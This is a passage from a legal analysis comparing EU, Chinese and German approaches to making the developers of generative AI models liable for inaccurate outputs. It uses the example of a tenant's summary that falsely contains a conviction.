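The tenant could not claim for distress, embarrassment or a lost tenancy alone. According to the preamble, privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If the false conviction led to diagnosed depression, she might have a claim, but she would still have to show that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The association could not claim for its corrupted file, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and the file is professional data.

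The directive fits the faulty instructions for relighting a gas boiler much better. They fell outside the GDPR, but burns are personal injury. The developer could still argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. In *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20, 2021), the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health column gave harmful advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin. The new preamble also states that information is not a product. The Court has not decided whether this defence would work for an assistant, but it seems weak because the assistant's function is to generate the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote.

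The rules also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows about the product, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Someone harmed by a model will rarely be able to inspect its weights, so these rules may matter as much as the new definition of a product. A separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier, including claims for harm that the product rules don't cover, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

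### China's duties on whoever provides the service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, put duties on companies that provide these services, expressly including those that do so through an API. The provider has the responsibilities of a producer of online content and, if personal information is involved, those of a "personal information processor". Chinese law uses this term for the party that decides the purposes and methods of processing, which the GDPR calls the controller.

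As written, the rule therefore makes an API provider in China responsible for both content and personal information, regardless of how much influence its customer had. The provider must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, and must respond to people's requests to correct or delete their information. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the problem by steps such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. It may use a filter as part of the correction, but is also expected to work on the model itself.

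An April 2023 draft was stricter. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating prohibited content. The final version replaced the guarantee of truth with a duty to take measures towards accuracy and dropped the deadline, presumably because no developer could have met either.

Chinese courts have not treated the remaining duty as a guarantee that every answer is correct. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and offered him compensation if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. It regarded the chatbot as a service, not a product, required proof of fault, and found that the provider had taken reasonable steps.

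The measures also apply only to services for the public. The association's assistant is for its staff, so an equivalent tool in China might fall outside them, even if the developer's openly sold API did not. The power that lets a regulator demand a correction also serves political control, since the content that providers must prevent includes anything the authorities consider subversive. The comparison still supports a narrower point, that a law can require the company running a model to correct it without calling that company a joint controller.

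### The German proposal to bind manufacturers

German authorities want a similar duty in the GDPR itself, whose preamble so far only encourages producers to consider data protection. On 4 December 2025 the German government backed the idea in its Federal Modernisation Agenda, which would shift some responsibilities from the users of standard IT products to their manufacturers and suppliers (Covington's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers* (2026)). The change aims to let organisations use these products lawfully without a long investigation of their own. The DSK endorsed the proposal on 12 December.

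The DSK contrasts the GDPR, which places most of its requirements at the end of the supply chain, with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which place requirements at the start. The DSK would later add product certification. A housing association could then look for a certified assistant instead of trying to assess a foundation model.

In June 2026 the authorities of the German states unanimously adopted a related proposal, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*. It would make manufacturers responsible for their applications under the GDPR, following the model of the AI Act. It would also replace individually agreed processor contracts with terms set by law. That could help with hosted models, because a developer could no longer write most of its own instructions into a standard contract.

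A separate DSK resolution on AI would require controllers to tell people expressly that an AI system is processing their data, and to tell them again when they request access to their data. This might help the tenant more than any design rule, because at present a false summary could easily affect her without her learning that software wrote it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), dated 11 June, on the proposal to amend the GDPR lists no duty on manufacturers. But the compromise text it describes would extend Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, to processors. The DSK had asked to extend only the rule on default settings.

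If that change became law, the developer could no longer leave design to its customers when it handles the tenant's file as a sub-processor. Article 25 requires measures that put the GDPR's principles, including accuracy, into practice, so a regulator might be able to ask what the developer had done to stop its service from inventing facts. The accuracy principle itself would still bind only controllers. The change would not affect a developer that processes none of the customer's data, for example because a cloud company hosts its model.

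Most of the debate has been about the legal basis for training. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 included a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS called a specific provision unnecessary because companies can already use that basis in some cases. By June the presidency had replaced the article with a recital, arguing that singling out one legal basis for AI would make the GDPR less neutral between technologies and might prejudge how controllers balance their interests against people's rights.

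Industry objected in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), which warned that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty and called for the article's return. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states put a provision of this kind back into the text in October. The activists at noyb called the result "digital expropriation". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, which keeps a right to object. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and any of this wording could change in the negotiations that follow.

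A firmer legal basis would make it easier for a developer to defend its training, but it would not make the developer a controller for the summary or require the model to be more accurate.

The Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data could have had a larger effect on the supply chain. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) objected that the plan would let companies in one processing chain reach different conclusions about whether the same dataset is personal data. The EDPB and EDPS also opposed letting the Commission decide, through implementing rules, when pseudonymised data stops being personal. They supported other parts of the package, including more time to report data breaches.

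The member states have kept the existing definition but want a new provision on pseudonymisation. The June text of that provision would write the main points of *EDPS v SRB*, the judgment on the coded comments sent to Deloitte, into the GDPR. Suppose the vendor replaces the tenant's name and address with a code before sending her file to the developer. The developer might then argue that it holds no personal data about her and so has no processor's duties towards her. But when the summary comes back, the vendor's software restores her name next to the invented conviction. Using a code protects her privacy, but it could also take the developer, the company best able to change the model's weights, out of the GDPR's chain of controllers and processors.

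### The case for and against a duty on makers

Supporters of a manufacturer's duty can point out that many organisations now have to assess the same product. Regulators also repeat work. According to *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, German authorities received well over 60,000 complaints in 2025 and had to examine each one individually. When complaints share a cause, a finding against the manufacturer could address it.

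Extending the GDPR to makers would change the law's structure, because the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and a maker may process none. Opponents can object on this ground, but it is hardly a reason against the change. EU law already regulates the makers of AI systems and connected devices, and legislators could extend the GDPR if they thought it useful.

A more serious problem is that a general duty to make every output accurate would hold the developer responsible for facts and uses it cannot check. The developer might protect itself by forbidding customers to use the model for anything involving named people, which would leave the housing officer without a useful tool. Customers might also test the model less if they believed a certificate had already established that its outputs were accurate.

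Another set of declarations could also add expense without improving the model, and the burden would be greatest for small developers. A developer may already owe documentation under the AI Act and security measures under the Cyber Resilience Act, and face claims under the Product Liability Directive.

These objections are stronger against a guarantee of accuracy than against a duty to deal with known faults. If several landlords report that summaries contain convictions that are not in the files, the developer can measure how often the error occurs and try to reduce it without knowing each tenant's history. The Product Liability Directive offers a workable limit, because it treats a manufacturer as in control of a product for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A similar limit in the GDPR would keep the developer of a hosted model responsible for repairing it, and leave the association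 responsible for choosing to use the summaries and for what its staff put on file.
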